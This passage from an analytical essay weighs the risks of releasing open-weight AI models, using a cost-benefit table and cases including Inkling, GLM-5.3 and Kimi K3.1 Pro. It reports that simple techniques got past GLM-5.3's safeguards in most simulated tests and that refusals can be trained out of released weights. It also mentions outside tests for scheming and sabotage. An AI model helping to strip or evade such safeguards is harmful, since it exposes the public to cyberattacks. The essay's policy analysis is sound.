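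The table applies this to three imaginary models. From each model to the next, the benefit doubles and the damage rises tenfold, while *p* stays at 1%. The last row assumes that the developer tests the model for a few months before deciding whether to release it. Testing costs a quarter of the benefit, catches 90% of the models that would cause a catastrophe, and never fails a safe one. A model that fails stays closed. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

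| | Weak model | Strong model | Very strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of publishing (*B*) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Damage from a catastrophe (*L*) | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Expected damage (*pL*) | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Net value of publishing at once | +4.5 | +5 | −30 |
| Net value of testing first | +3.7 | +6.9 | +9.9 |

The developer should publish the weak model at once, because testing would lose more value than it saves. It should test the strong model first, although publishing at once would still do more good than harm. Publishing the very strong model at once is worse than never publishing it, even though that model offers the largest benefit. Immediate publication breaks even at a 10% probability of catastrophe for the weak model, 2% for the strong model and 0.4% for the very strong model.

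The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the damage growing faster than the benefit. If both only doubled each time, publication would always be worthwhile. There is some reason to expect the damage to grow faster, at least in biology, because most people could use the closed model anyway, which limits the benefit of publication, while nothing similar limits the damage from a pandemic. Someone who thinks defenders gain more than attackers would put *p* at zero or below, and publication would then always be worthwhile.

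For the very strong model, the tests also have to catch more than about 70% of the dangerous models for testing first to be better than never publishing. Testers are more likely to reach that rate for a known danger, such as hacking, than for a hidden backdoor.

The chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model on the same day reduces the net benefit or harm of publishing immediately, but it doesn't make a harmful release beneficial.

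Testing does so well in the example because holding back a safe model loses only a few months of benefits, while publishing a dangerous one is permanent. AISI makes the same point about open-weight models, warning that their growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

### Staged release and the tests of Inkling

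*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates. Thinking Machines Lab proposes a version with several stages before publication, such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would pick "the most open option the evidence supports". That evidence concerns the world as well as the model, so weights that would be too dangerous to publish today may be safe once organisations have patched their systems.

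The company tested its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in three ways. It ran internal tests of dangerous knowledge, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. It gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, it fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. This last test matters most for open weights, because an attacker can modify the model after its release.

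Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible test for a model that isn't at the frontier, but risk can accumulate if every developer uses it. Suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, and nobody considers that increase material. After 14 releases the danger has nearly doubled (1.05¹⁴ = 1.98), although every model passed its developer's test. A fixed limit would prevent this, but Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

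### GLM-5.3 after two weeks of testing

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August was much quicker. Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Tests can be run in two weeks, but most hospitals and water companies would need longer to act on the results.

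Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, describe Z.ai's safeguards as systems that screen requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring.

In September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger refusals may have helped less than that gap suggests, because people with the weights can train refusals away. GLM-5.3's underlying ability matters more. They found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, and concluded that its release significantly increased what malicious users can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

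Testers at a competitor rated GLM-5.3 highly, and so did others. The competitor's testers cite CAISI's judgement that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. These results measure what attackers could do with the model but don't show how many have used it.

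Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed developers. This is a reasonable case for broad access, but it doesn't explain why two weeks was enough. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai staff helped write, calls for more caution with open weights than with closed models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

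As training on Kimi K3.1 Pro continued, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Constantin reports that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored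 85.7%, so the cuts kept Kimi below a level that a public model had already reached.

Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it would be useful if more did. However, outsiders can't repeat it, because Moonshot has released neither its test nor the version without the cuts. The UK institute did find that the released model matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which confirms that a great deal of hacking ability remained.

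Moonshot says that open weights shouldn't extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that the ability should spread gradually. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. But criminals can do much less with a closed model that has filters and monitoring than with downloaded weights, so those months exposed the public to only part of the risk. A rise from 33% to 81% between July and November is also not very gradual.

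The same figures show a problem with testing models before release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. K3, whose weights Moonshot had already published, could therefore become far better at hacking than its own score suggested. Anyone with enough chips and skill could try to produce that improvement, or put back what Moonshot removed from the newer model. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. A developer deciding whether to publish has to consider what others may add to the model later, which is harder to test than what it can do now.

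### The danger of a few powerful holders

Keeping models closed also becomes more dangerous as they get stronger. A ruler or company that wants to abuse its power has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A sufficiently capable model could do much of the work those people do. If only two or three organisations have such a model, everyone else has to trust the leaders of those organisations and the governments that can give them orders. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*.

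The example above leaves this danger out. Suppose that keeping the very strong model closed permanently could allow an abuse of power as costly as the catastrophe, and that publishing the model would prevent it. If the chance of that abuse were more than 0.6%, publishing at once would be better than never publishing, because 0.6% of $5,000 billion is $30 billion, the amount that immediate publication loses. Testing first would usually still be better, because the delay would matter much only if the danger arose within a few months.

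Amodei replies on Anthropic's website that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would not expose it, and the government could use the published ones too. Having the same weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, because a government with 100,000 suitable servers can run 10,000 times as many copies of a model as a university with ten.

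This reply is a strong objection to the claim that publishing weights would make everyone equal, but having ten copies of a model may still be much better than having none. A university could use them to study what such models can do, recognise their misuse and build defences. A good public model also reduces the advantage of having a secret one. Developers could provide some of this benefit by sharing weights only with universities and safety institutes in many countries, though people who distrust those institutions would gain little protection.

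The argument about power also conflicts with the adaptation buffer, because only a few organisations have a capability during the months when defenders are preparing for it. Faster progress makes this conflict worse. If other developers' models are also improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, a five-month lag now covers as much progress as a ten-month lag used to. That would give defenders twice as much to prepare for in the same time and put the organisations with the best models twice as far ahead of everyone else.
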